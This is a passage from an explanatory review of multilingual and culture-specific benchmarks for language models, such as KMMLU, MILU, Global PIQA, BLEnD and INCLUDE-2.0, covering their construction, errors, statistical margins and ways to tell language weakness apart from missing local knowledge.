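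Exams also allow models to be compared with people. Human results were available for about 90% of the exams in KMMLU, and the average was 62.6%. Most of the licensing exams require 80% to pass. GPT-4, the best of the 27 models in 2024, scored 59.95%. On Korean history, however, it scored 35%, while HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, scored 44%. A local test should be able to reveal such reversals, but some subjects have only 100 questions. If history is one of them, a nine-point difference could easily be chance.

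Son and colleagues kept a draft of KMMLU public for six months and changed 741 items after users reported problems. In *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) later had GPT-4o check the whole test for errors, and it flagged 7.66% of the questions. Some gave away the answer, which raised models' scores, and others were too unclear for models to find the official answer. The test also had a 5.46% overlap with KMMLU's own training set, and 1.88% of the data appeared in the Korean part of a large web collection that developers use to train models.

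Hong and colleagues therefore built a new test, KMMLU-Pro, from the Korean government's exam papers for 14 professions. They used only the latest year's papers and plan to replace them annually, so that models are less likely to have seen the questions. They also applied the official pass rules, which for most licences require 60% overall and at least 40% in every subject. OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy, 78.1%, but passed only 10 exams. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 12 with an accuracy of 77.7%, because its results were more even.

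The leading models did well in medicine and poorly in law. According to *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test that includes images, scores on the medical licensing exams were close to those on OpenAI's translated MMLU, while the gap in law was substantially larger. A developer could therefore rely on the translated medical questions with some confidence, but not on the legal ones. These scores are also out of date, since *KMMMU* reports that most existing Korean tests now leave models little room to improve.

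The Arabic counterpart shows how much the coverage of an exam-based test can depend on who collects the exams. For *ArabicMMLU* (Koto, Li and colleagues, 2024), ten native speakers copied 14,575 questions by hand from public sources over two months. The questions come from eight countries and include history, Islamic studies and driving tests. Of these questions, 42% are from Jordan, 2% from Morocco and less than 1% from Saudi Arabia, and none are labelled as coming from Algeria, Iraq or Sudan. Jordan probably dominates because four of the ten collectors were Jordanian, and three of those four had a target of 2,000 questions each.

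Two Arabic speakers checked 100 of the questions and found that 4 had the wrong answer key. With a sample this small, the true share of wrong keys could be about 2% to 10%. GPT-4 scored 72.5% in 2024.

#### MILU and its errors

India's exams are a rich source of test questions because each state sets its own, often in its own language. *MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) takes questions from more than 1,500 of these exams and compares some with similar questions from MMLU.

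| MMLU | MILU |
|---|---|
| the principle that the US Supreme Court established in *Marbury v. Madison* | a decision by the government of Maharashtra in November 2001 that changed education |
| how to measure the wavelength of a guitar string's sound | what type of vibrations a sitar produces |
| the aim of the Gramm-Rudman Acts, American budget laws of the 1980s | how much money small farmers receive under an Indian support scheme |

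The test contains 79,617 questions on 41 subjects, in English and ten other languages of India. Verma and colleagues wanted at least 100 questions on every subject in every language. Where they had too few, they used GPT-4o to translate some of the English ones. Translations make up 25% of the test overall, but under 1% in Hindi, 24% in Bengali, 69% in Odia, 78% in Malayalam and 83% in Punjabi. The translated questions also come from Indian exams, so they are still about India. But a Punjabi score mostly measures how well a model answers exam questions machine-translated from English, and it has little to do with what schools in Punjab teach.

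*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, October 2026) reported an audit of MILU. AI4Bharat, an Indian research group, had led the work on the original test. The auditors removed the questions they could not fix and released the rest as MILU-1.5.

| Type of error | Removed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| incomplete question | 2,234 | 37 |
| translation error | 525 | 482 |
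| missing figure or passage | 480 | 0 |
| badly formed question | 172 | 232 |
| two identical options | 156 | 0 |
| Total | 3,567 | 751 |

About 5% of the test was faulty, and most of the faults were unrelated to translation. Some questions were about a chart that was no longer there, and others offered options such as "1 and 3" without the numbered statements. The original team had checked samples by hand, but these faults remained. The three models that NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested on both versions scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the audited one. The similar gains suggest that the errors affected the models' scores more than their ranking.

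MILU-1.5 has the most recent results in this group. GPT-4o averaged 74.7% on the original MILU in 2024. The table shows seven of the ten models in the 2026 comparison, which included only models that anyone can download.

| Model | MILU-1.5 |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-120B | 90.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 87.2% |
| sarvam-105b-1026 | 84.4% |
| Gnani-evon-v3.3-30B | 80.0% |
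| Qwen3-30B | 78.7% |
| Sarvam-30b | 74.7% |

NVIDIA's own model scored highest. The Sarvam models were built for Indian languages, but the larger one scored below Google's Gemma, which is less than a third of its size. A model built for a country's languages therefore does not necessarily score higher on knowledge of that country than a good general model.

Exams are also limited, in a way no audit can fix, to what a ministry or professional body wants people to learn, and to the official language. If the national curriculum leaves out a people's history, the exam will too.

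### Items that speakers write themselves

Many languages have no exams to collect. *Global PIQA* covers more of them than any test above because its organisers asked researchers to write items in their own languages. More than 350 unpaid volunteers from over 65 countries took part and became co-authors of the paper. The main part has 100 items in each of 136 language varieties, including regional forms such as Brazilian Portuguese.

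The format comes from PIQA, an English test of common sense about physical things. Each item has a prompt and two solutions, only one of which is correct. The prompt might be a goal, such as cooking a local dish, and the solutions might be two methods that differ in one step. Writers had to choose things an average native speaker would know and make the wrong solution plausible.

Most of the 146 groups of writers wrote everything by hand. One group spent a month adapting sentences that family and friends had said, and another read its items aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural. Sixteen groups started from a language model's drafts, and the two that kept count threw away 78% and 85% of them. A Tamil group gave up on model drafts because they were "consistently inadequate".

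The organisers then read English translations of the items, removed those that did not fit the task or were too easy, and favoured items about local foods, customs or sayings, which make up 59.9% of the final set. Native speakers checked 97.8% of the items at least twice. The last round still led to changes in 7.3%, so a single check would have left many flaws.

A second, parallel part has the same 103 questions in 131 varieties. Two English speakers wrote them with as little local content as possible, a model translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. Some questions were still hard to translate. The organisers dropped an item on whether sugar melts or dissolves because at least 25 of the varieties use one verb for both. Urhobo, a Nigerian language, has words for only red, white and black, so its translator borrowed "blue" and "yellow". Ekpeye, also from Nigeria, has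 no terms for north, south, east and west, so its version lost two more questions.

The latest results include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026, although newer models have since appeared. Some of the tested models averaged over 90% on both parts. Gemma 4 31B, the best downloadable model in the study, averaged 82.4% on the parallel part, with 88.1% for European languages and 60.5% for those of sub-Saharan Africa. The table shows the best score any model reached in six of the weakest languages.

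| Language | Parallel questions (guessing: 25%) | Local items (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% |

The columns are hard to compare because guessing is worth twice as much on the local items. A common correction estimates the share of questions that a model knows, on the assumption that it guesses the rest:

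known = (score − guessing) / (100 − guessing).

For Lingala, this correction gives (92 − 25) / 75 = 89% on the parallel questions and (72 − 50) / 50 = 44% on the local ones, which widens the gap from 20 points to 45. *Global PIQA* suggests that models understand Lingala better than they know the lives of its speakers, but also warns that the local questions are harder in some languages than in others. For Ekpeye, the corrected scores are 11% on the parallel questions and 30% on the local ones, so no model in the study had much ability in the language.

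The main weakness is that the writers are mostly language-technology researchers. The paper describes their items as snapshots that do not necessarily represent whole cultures. A few educated people may have written all 100 items for a language with millions of speakers, and the small number of items is also a problem.

#### What 100 items can show

Suppose a model gets 90% of a language's 100 items right. If the items are a random sample of all the items that speakers might have written, the standard error is

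√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03,

or three percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about six points, so the model's true score could be anywhere between 84% and 96%.

The difference between scores in two languages carries the uncertainty of both. If the model scores around 90% in each, the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points, and the margin of error is about eight. Scores of 92% in one language and 86% in another therefore do not establish that the model is better in the first. Halving the margin would take four times as many items.

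Comparing only the best and worst languages makes chance differences look even larger. If a model's true score were exactly 90% in all 136 varieties, its highest and lowest measured scores would probably still be about 15 points apart, so a reported gap of that size could be due entirely to chance.

On the parallel part of *Global PIQA*, the best proprietary model had a gap of 68 points between its best and worst languages. Each language's score is based on 103 questions, so its standard error is at most 4.9 points, and the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most 7 points. The gap is nearly ten times that, which is too large to be chance, even allowing for the fact that the two languages were chosen because they had the highest and lowest scores.

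Translation problems could explain part of the 68-point difference. Ekpeye's translator had to change an average of 274 characters per question, compared with 25 across all languages, and the organisers required only one native speaker to check each translation. But flawed wording would have to ruin most of the questions to explain the whole difference.

### Questions about everyday life

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge that people rarely write down, such as what their neighbours keep in the backyard or give children as a snack. The researchers put the same questions to residents of 16 countries and regions, including Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria, North Korea and West Java.

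1. At least two native speakers from each place suggest questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work.
2. The researchers remove duplicates and questions that make sense in only one country, which leaves 500. One is "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?"
3. Five people from each place answer every question in their own words. In most places, they must have lived there for more than half their lives.
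4. One or two others from the same place remove answers that rest on a misunderstanding and merge different wordings of the same answer.

A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of the residents' answers. A multiple-choice version in English uses other countries' answers as the wrong options, so a question about what children eat in West Java requires knowledge specific to West Java.

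The residents often disagreed. On average, 3.16 of the five gave the most popular answer. The average scores of the 16 models tested, which are now outdated, were much lower for poor countries than for rich ones.

| Place and language | Average score |
|---|---|
| United States, English | 79.2% |
| Spain, Spanish | 69.1% |
| Iran, Persian | 50.8% |
| North Korea, Korean | 41.9% |
| Northern Nigeria, Hausa | 21.2% |
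| Ethiopia, Amharic | 12.2% |

GPT-4, the best model in the study, scored 31.6 points higher on questions about South Korea than on questions about North Korea, although both countries speak Korean. Many of its wrong answers about North Korea described life in South Korea. For West Java, it repeatedly answered food questions with *seblak*, a well-known local dish. 48% of the wrong answers about Ethiopia that reviewers examined were stereotypes.

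The 12.2% for Ethiopia probably understates how often the models answered correctly. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring program misses some correct answers because of how they are worded, even with software that reduces words to their basic forms. Such misses are likely to be more common in Amharic than in English. But models also did worst on the underrepresented countries in the multiple-choice version, where the wording of an answer doesn't affect the score, so scoring errors cannot explain the whole pattern.

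The more basic weakness is that only five residents, sometimes from the same town, supplied all the accepted answers for a country. An Ethiopian from another region might give an ordinary answer that the test counts as wrong.

#### CulturalBench and its two formats

*CulturalBench* covers 45 countries and regions and lets its contributors choose the topics. A contributor describes something from daily life, such as Singaporeans' habit of leaving a packet of tissues on a seat to reserve it. An AI assistant turns this into a question with four options. The contributor then tries it on another model and revises it to make it harder.

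Contributors wrote more than 3,600 questions. Five people who had grown up in the region then answered each one and could choose several options or none. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed, which left 1,696. This rule makes the answer key more reliable than BLEnD's, but it also removes questions about customs that vary within a country.

The easy format is ordinary multiple choice. In the hard format, the model labels each of the four options separately as true or false, and gets credit only if all four labels are correct.

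| | Guessing | OpenAI o1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy format | 25% | 89.6% | 92.4% |
| Hard format | 6.25% | 61.4% | 92.4% |

These scores are also out of date. *CulturalBench* attributes the drop to the fact that multiple choice lets a model guess from associations. As evidence, it tests a method that ignores the question and picks the option whose wording is most closely associated with the country's name, as chopsticks are with China. This method scored 40.4%, well above chance.

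Some of the drop is simple arithmetic, however. A model that judges each option correctly 88.5% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right in

0.885⁴ = 61%

of cases. So o1 could have scored 61% on the hard format while being right about nearly nine options in ten. The large gap between formats is not by itself proof that it was guessing on the easy one.

The human baseline also needs care because it is the same for both formats, although people would surely make more mistakes if they had to make four judgements per question. It probably comes from the five people whose votes decided the correct answers. At least four of them agreed on every question, so their average could hardly have been below 80%. New volunteers from the same countries would be a fairer comparison and might score lower.

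The most useful result may be the models' lower scores on the 142 questions with more than one correct answer. They averaged 20.9% on these and 49.6% on questions with a single answer, while people's scores on the two types differed by only 6.1 points. For example, when asked which utensils people in China use, a model tends to choose chopsticks and reject the spoon. The regional results are less certain because the 1,696 questions average only 38 per region across 45 regions. At a score of 60%, the margin of error on 38 questions is about 16 points.

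### Experts with grading rubrics

All the tests described so far have short answers that a program can check. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a test of open questions about India, which a model answers in its own words. The test has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. The questions cover ten areas, such as food, law, literature and religion.

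OpenAI recruited 261 experts, including a Telugu screenwriter, a professor of Odishan temple architecture and a chess grandmaster. For each question, the expert wrote an ideal answer, an English translation and a rubric, which is a weighted list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. Other experts reviewed the result until everyone approved it. A language model grades the tested models' answers against the rubric.

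Suppose a rubric for a question about a temple gives five points for naming the style, three for explaining the shape of the tower and two for naming the period. An answer that gives the style and the period but not the explanation scores 7 out of 10. A multiple-choice question could not give this partial credit or test whether a model can explain anything. But the rubric score depends on the grader, which may have little knowledge of Odishan temples, and a detailed rubric only reduces that risk.

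OpenAI tried every draft question on its own best models, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5, and kept only the questions that most of these models failed. This makes the test hard, so it will take longer before scores are too high for it to be useful. It also makes some comparisons unfair. Suppose two equally good models each answer half of the drafts well, and their successes are unrelated. If OpenAI kept only the drafts that the first model failed, that model would score 0% on the finished test and the second would score 50%. OpenAI used several models and a majority rule, so the real effect is weaker but in the same direction. OpenAI acknowledges that the selection could disadvantage its models against other companies' models.

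The same selection can exaggerate progress. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some questions stayed in the test because models failed them by chance. A later model that is no better will not fail all of these questions again, so it will appear to have improved. OpenAI reports that its models have improved significantly on IndQA, and intends the test mainly for measuring such change over time. These comparisons are safest between models that played no part in the selection.

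GPT-5 scored below 40% when the test came out in November 2025, according to the news site Parameter. That score is now too old to indicate much about how well the models of late 2026 would do.

### Why scores in different languages are not comparable

When each language has its own questions, a lower score in one language may simply mean that its questions are harder, as in the earlier example of a Yoruba exam. TyDi QA is the clearest example because people answered the same questions as the model.

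| Language | Multilingual BERT | Human annotator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0 | 54.4 | 10.4 |
| Japanese | 30.4 | 53.3 | 22.9 |
| Bengali | 47.7 | 79.1 | 31.4 |
| Telugu | 74.3 | 93.3 | 19.0 |

The model scored much higher in Telugu than in English, but this does not show that it understood Telugu better. Human annotators also scored 39 points higher in Telugu, because the Telugu questions, or the rules for matching answers to them, were easier. The model also had more than twice as many training examples in Telugu as in English. Clark and colleagues answer "Unfortunately, no" when they ask whether readers can compare scores across languages, and OpenAI warns that IndQA is "not a language leaderboard".

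NVIDIA and AI4Bharat do not observe this limit. They describe the English and Indian-language scores on MILU-1.5 as directly comparable, and report that all ten models scored higher in English. Most of the questions come from different exams in each language, so easier English exams could account for part of the difference, although the models may well be better in English.

BLEnD still has some of this problem, even though it uses the same 500 questions for every country. It counts any resident's answer as correct, so a question is easier in a country where the five residents gave five different answers than in one where they all agreed.

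Subtracting the human score, as in the last column of the table, removes some of the difference in difficulty between languages. This works only if the human test-takers are equally skilled and careful in every language, which is hard to guarantee. Parallel questions are better for comparing languages, which is why Global PIQA includes them, but they bring back the problems of translation and leave out local knowledge.

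Comparing two models within one language is much safer, because both answer the same questions. A Lingala speaker can use Global PIQA's local items to choose between two models if the gap in their scores is wide enough. If 20% of the items are answered correctly by only one of the models, as in the earlier MMLU example, one model has to lead by about nine percentage points before the speaker can be reasonably sure it is better.

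## When a model misses a local question, does it lack the language or the knowledge?

Suppose a model scores 57% on Amharic questions about Ethiopia. It might understand 95% of the questions and know the answers to 60% of those, or understand 60% and know the answers to 95% of those. Leaving guessing aside, both cases give a score of 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%, so the developer can't tell from the score which problem to fix. A model that lacks the facts needs more text about Ethiopia, while a model that misreads Amharic needs more Amharic text on any subject.

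A model can also understand the question but answer with facts about the wrong country. *Beyond translation*, an article from the Swiss university EPFL, gives the example of a chatbot that answers a question about Greek traffic rules in fluent Greek but bases its answer on British law.

### Training a model on Basque text

*BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,756 quiz questions in Basque, each with three options, and professional English translations of them. Roughly half are about the Basque Country (for example, where Julian Retegi, a champion of the ball game pelota, was born). The others are of wider interest (for example, who wrote the soundtrack for the James Bond films).

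On the English version, GPT-4 Turbo scored 91.7% on the global questions and 72.2% on the local ones. The average gap across all the models was 26.7 points. Weak Basque cannot explain the gap, because the questions were in English. But the local questions may be harder. The options for Retegi's birthplace are Areso, Eratsun and Eraso, which few people outside the region could tell apart. The original quizzes also mislabeled some questions as local or global. One "local" question that the best models missed is about the number of species of echidna, an animal of Australia and New Guinea. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that Basque names in the questions give models clues to the answers. If so, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

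Testing a model on the same questions before and after training avoids the problem of differing question difficulty. Etxaniz and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 with a version trained further on Basque text.

| Llama 2 70B | Local, in English | Global, in English | Local, in Basque | Global, in Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.2% | 77.7% | 37.4% | 54.2% |
| After Basque training | 62.6% | 73.6% | 64.9% | 72.2% |

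The model could already read English, so its 13.5-point gain on local questions in English is good evidence of new knowledge. On global questions, its English score fell by four points while its Basque score rose by 18. The Basque rise must come mainly from better Basque, since the model had not learned more about the world in general. On local questions in Basque, where both improvements help, it gained 27.5 points.

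Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, separated language from knowledge more sharply with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one version on requests and answers that Llama had generated in English and another model had translated into Basque. This material contains little about the Basque Country. They trained another version on 4.3 million Basque documents, including news and Wikipedia articles. All scores below are for questions in Basque.

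| Llama 3.1 8B | Grammar | Global questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 67.1% | 45.0% |
| Trained on translated requests and answers | 83.7% | 69.6% | 43.0% |
| Trained on Basque documents | 92.7% | 73.9% | 66.3% |

The translated material raised the grammar score by 14 points, but the score on local questions fell by two. A model can therefore learn a good deal of Basque without learning anything more about the Basque Country. With Basque documents and English instructions, the 70B version of Llama scored 77.7% on the local questions, ahead of GPT-4o's 74.8%, although GPT-4o did better on the global ones. These models are now old, but the experiments still separate language from knowledge more clearly than any others, because the researchers controlled what the models learned.

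### Sorting exam questions by how local they are

Few languages have had such an experiment, so for the others researchers have to infer the cause from the scores of finished models. The largest attempt is *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the exam collection described above. It has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, including 32 African languages. About 78% of the questions had not appeared in a published test before.

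Each question belongs to one of four categories.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | the answer is the same everywhere | a law of physics |
| Region-conditional | the answer depends on the country's rules or institutions | the speed limit in towns |
| Region-anchored | a fixed fact about one place that is widely documented | a country's capital |
| Region-embedded | a fixed fact about one place that is recorded mainly in local sources | the name of a traditional instrument |

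The table shows the results for four commercial models and for Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models that anyone can download. Each cell gives the score in the original language, then the score on an English translation. All scores are averages that weight every language equally. The same companies have since released newer models.

| Category | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemma 4 31B |
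|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | 81.1 / 75.5 | 78.7 / 76.0 | 77.0 / 76.0 | 72.1 / 73.2 | 70.9 / 72.1 |
| Conditional | 77.7 / 69.7 | 76.2 / 71.6 | 75.9 / 67.7 | 64.8 / 64.4 | 66.5 / 65.2 |
| Anchored | 86.4 / 81.7 | 86.1 / 82.5 | 83.3 / 82.2 | 79.4 / 80.4 | 80.0 / 77.9 |
| Embedded | 75.2 / 63.3 | 72.5 / 63.4 | 67.0 / 60.8 | 62.5 / 55.7 | 57.0 / 51.0 |

When questions were asked in their original languages, the four commercial models scored 14.5 points lower on average on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. Both categories use the same languages, so poor language understanding is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Romanou and colleagues conclude that knowing widely documented facts about a region does not imply knowing facts found mainly in local sources.

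But the categories also differ in difficulty. All five models did better on region-anchored questions than on region-agnostic ones, presumably because naming a capital is easier than solving an equation. Region-embedded questions may also be harder for people, but the paper has no human scores to check this.

#### A model's view of what is well documented

The labels are a bigger problem, because GPT-5.5 sorted all the questions and was also one of the models tested. To separate region-anchored from region-embedded questions, it had to judge whether major English-language sources reliably document a fact. A language model may tend to classify facts it can recall as well documented and unfamiliar ones as obscure. If so, the region-embedded category would partly be a collection of facts that models can't recall.

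Even a weak tendency of this kind could produce the whole drop. Suppose a model knows the answers to 800 of 1,000 equally well-documented questions. It labels 70% of those 800 as region-anchored, but only 50% of the other 200. The region-anchored group then has 560 questions whose answers the model knows and 100 whose answers it doesn't, while the region-embedded group has 240 and 100. The model scores 560 / 660 = 85% on the first group and 240 / 340 = 71% on the second, a 14-point gap with no difference in documentation.

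To check the labels, two AI experts sorted 100 of the questions themselves. GPT-5.5 agreed with them 79.5% of the time on average. With four equally common categories, luck alone would give 25%, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond luck, is

κ = (0.795 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.73.

The paper's main text gives 0.676 as the agreement between GPT-5.5 and the human experts, but the appendix gives that figure for the two experts with each other and 0.727 for GPT-5.5 with the experts. Either figure shows good agreement, but the experts worked from English translations and were not specialists in the countries concerned, so they may have made the same mistakes as GPT-5.5 about what is well documented in Ghana.

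GPT-5.5's score fell 13.6 points between the two categories, compared with 11.2 for Gemini and 16.3 for Claude. If the labels closely followed GPT-5.5's own knowledge, its score should have fallen more than those of the other models, so a bias specific to GPT-5.5 is less likely. The labels could still reflect gaps that the models share, because models that learned from similar web text would tend to lack the same facts.

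Measures that do not depend on a model's judgement would settle the matter, and Romanou and colleagues call for one. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) checked whether the answers to Japanese quiz questions had their own Wikipedia articles. Models did much worse when the answer had none, while people's results hardly changed. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) instead counted how often the topics of a quiz test appeared in a model's public training data. The Japanese result makes it likely that models have more trouble with poorly documented facts, but how much of the 14.5 points is due to this remains uncertain.

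### Asking each question in two languages

The English translations allow a more direct comparison. If a model misses a question in Hausa but gets it right in English, it has the fact and the problem is probably its Hausa. If it misses both, it probably lacks the fact. The table shows how often each of the four outcomes occurred on region-specific questions, meaning all those outside the region-agnostic category. The shares for "both right" and "both wrong" follow from the scores Romanou and colleagues report.

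| Model | Both right | Right only in the original | Right only in English | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.3% | 13.6% | 3.8% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.3% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 20.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.2% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.9% | 13.0% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Gemini missed 21.1% of these questions in the original language, and it still missed more than four-fifths of those when they were asked in English. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, correctly answered more than a third of the questions it had missed when they were asked in English.

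A model may answer a question correctly only in English because of a lucky guess. If it guesses separately in each language, with a 25% chance of being right each time, it will be right only in English 18.75% of the time (0.25 × 0.75) and wrong in both languages 56.25% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). Guessing would therefore produce one English-only correct answer for every three questions missed in both languages. Gemini had fewer than that, so lucky guesses could account for all of its English-only correct answers. Llama had more than one for every two questions missed in both languages, which is too many for guessing alone.

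Llama's results on the region-agnostic questions confirm that its problem is largely language. Of the regional questions it answered correctly in English, it missed 57.5% in the original language. For region-agnostic questions, which require no local knowledge, the figure was 54.2%. Gemini's two figures were 9.3% and 10.5%. For all 20 downloadable models, the regional figure was at most 5.8 percentage points higher than the region-agnostic one.

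A weak model's wrong answer in a smaller language often comes from misreading the question. The best models' wrong answers more often come from missing knowledge or a flawed question.

#### Where the missing facts are

Romanou and colleagues also looked for facts that models in general seem to lack. They call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. Of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions, 13.6% were knowledge-dark. The table shows countries with at least 2,000 such questions and an above-average share of knowledge-dark ones.

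| Country | Questions | Knowledge-dark |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 5,708 | 34.2% |
| Nigeria | 8,406 | 30.0% |
| Ethiopia | 2,013 | 25.3% |
| Paraguay | 2,897 | 17.4% |
| Iran | 7,175 | 16.8% |
| Kenya | 2,189 | 15.2% |

Qatar, Israel and Hungary also had shares above 30%, but each had fewer than 260 questions. The exams differ by country, and the paper warns against using the benchmark to compare models' knowledge of different countries. The ranking is therefore only a rough guide to where knowledge is missing.

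Some of these questions may be faulty. If all 23 models guessed at random, about six would answer a question correctly. But about half of the knowledge-dark questions in Ghana and Nigeria, and most of those in Qatar, had significantly fewer correct answers than guessing would give. A lack of knowledge alone would not lead models to choose the same wrong option, but a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key could.

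Two low scores suggest that the answer keys are faulty. Gemini got only 31.7% of the 350 Galician questions right, although Galician is closely related to Portuguese and Gemini scored 94.3% in Turkish. In Oromo, one of Ethiopia's main languages, the best model scored 27.0% on 993 questions, barely better than guessing. About a fifth of the Ethiopian questions are in Oromo, so a faulty key there would noticeably raise Ethiopia's share of missing facts. Native speakers checked that the questions matched the source documents, but a speaker of each language should also answer a sample of them.

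#### Languages that several countries share

A language can also have speakers in countries with very different laws and histories. INCLUDE-2.0 has questions in Spanish from 20 countries and in Arabic from eight. Romanou and colleagues calculated how much better models did on each country's questions in the original language than in English. On average, models scored 3.6 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions from mainland China, but 1.2 points lower on questions from Hong Kong. One possible reason is that Hong Kong, a former British colony, is better documented in English. In five of 16 Spanish-speaking countries, the gap between Spanish and English scores differed from the Spanish average by more than the margin of error, when chance would typically produce about one such country.

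These figures measure how much the original wording helps, not how much models know about each country. They also can't show whether a model would apply British law to a Greek question, because the prompts name each question's country. Chatbot users often don't mention theirs.

### What the English translation leaves out

All four commercial models did better on regional questions in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. This might mean that models recall local facts more easily in the local language, perhaps because they learned them in it. *CulturALL* (2026), a test of practical tasks set in particular cultures, found a similar difference of eight points, but suggests that translation may lose cultural nuances. If so, a model's low score in English is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

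INCLUDE-2.0 gives reason to suspect the translations. Gemini scored 5.6 points higher in the original language even on region-agnostic questions, which require no local knowledge. The benchmark's largest subject is language and linguistics, with 28,000 questions. A question about which of four Hausa words is spelled correctly has no answer after translation into English. BertaQA's translators left out questions that required knowing Basque, but every question in INCLUDE-2.0 has an English version.

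GPT-5.5 made these translations too, and nobody has checked them all. A translator unfamiliar with a local dish or ceremony is likely to translate its name badly. The English question may then be unanswerable for the same facts that GPT-5.5 lacks, and a translation error will look like missing knowledge. GPT-5.5 may also have an advantage on questions it worded itself. It scored 2.2 points below Gemini in the original languages but matched it in English, though this could also be because GPT-5.5 is relatively stronger in English.

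Human translation reduces these problems. For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), native speakers wrote 500 questions in each of 31 languages about locally relevant Wikipedia articles, and people translated them into English. Llama 3.1 405B still scored 6.4 points higher in the original languages than in English, Gemini 2.0 Flash 6.1 and GPT-4o 3.1. When the best models answered a question correctly in at least one of the two languages, they answered it correctly in both less than half the time.

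The scoring explains some of this. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer, and chat models often added extra words, especially in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored under 5% in English for this reason, so Hupkes and Bogoychev left it out of the comparison. The Llama result is more reliable because it comes from a version without chat training, which followed the answer format well. It suggests that the advantage of the local language is partly real, at least for some models.

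Comparing models also avoids the translation problem, since they all answer the same translated questions. Mosolova and Seddah gave 3,300 quiz questions to 30 models in six European languages. The average score was 51% in English and 46% in German, but LLaMmlein, a model built for German, scored 43% in English and 46% in German. Poor translation can't explain why LLaMmlein scores higher in German while most models score lower. However, LLaMmlein may just be better at German, and ruling this out requires a second set of questions that involve no local knowledge.

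### Measuring ability separately from difficulty

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested 79 models in 13 languages on two such sets. The first consists of the 2,058 culturally agnostic questions from Global MMLU. The second has between 73 and 1,000 culture-specific questions per language, mostly from local exams. The researchers translated these questions into English with Claude Sonnet 4, and native speakers then removed any with a flawed translation or no real cultural content.

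To compare results on two different sets, they used an item response model, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the questions' difficulty together. The simplest version, also called the Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%.

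Zhang and colleagues gave each model a separate ability for each set of questions and each language. They assumed that a question is equally difficult in both languages, that a single number is enough to describe ability in each case, and that a model's answers are otherwise independent of each other. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − *b*,

so *b* cancels when one subtracts a model's result in English from its result on the same question in Telugu. This leaves the difference in ability. They calculated three gaps:

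- **GlobalGap:** ability in the local language minus ability in English, on culturally agnostic questions.
- **LocalGap:** the same difference on culture-specific questions.
- **KnowledgeGap:** LocalGap minus GlobalGap.

GlobalGap is meant to measure general command of the language, so subtracting it from LocalGap should leave the advantage that the local language gives in recalling local knowledge. The table shows averages for groups of languages, ordered from least text to most.

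| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

Models did slightly worse in Telugu and Nepali than in English on local questions, and much worse on general questions. Something therefore seems to have made up for most of their weakness in these languages when the questions were local. KnowledgeGap was positive for 98% of the model-language pairs in the main results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the local language usually gives models better access to local knowledge, but that their weak command of the language hides this advantage.

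#### Why the advantage may be smaller

Translation errors could create much of this result. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, and the local questions were translated from the local language into English. Errors in the first translation lower GlobalGap and errors in the second raise LocalGap, so both make KnowledgeGap larger. The native speakers checked only the translations into English. In Global MMLU, the Greek, Nepali, Polish and Dutch versions are mostly unedited Google Translate output.

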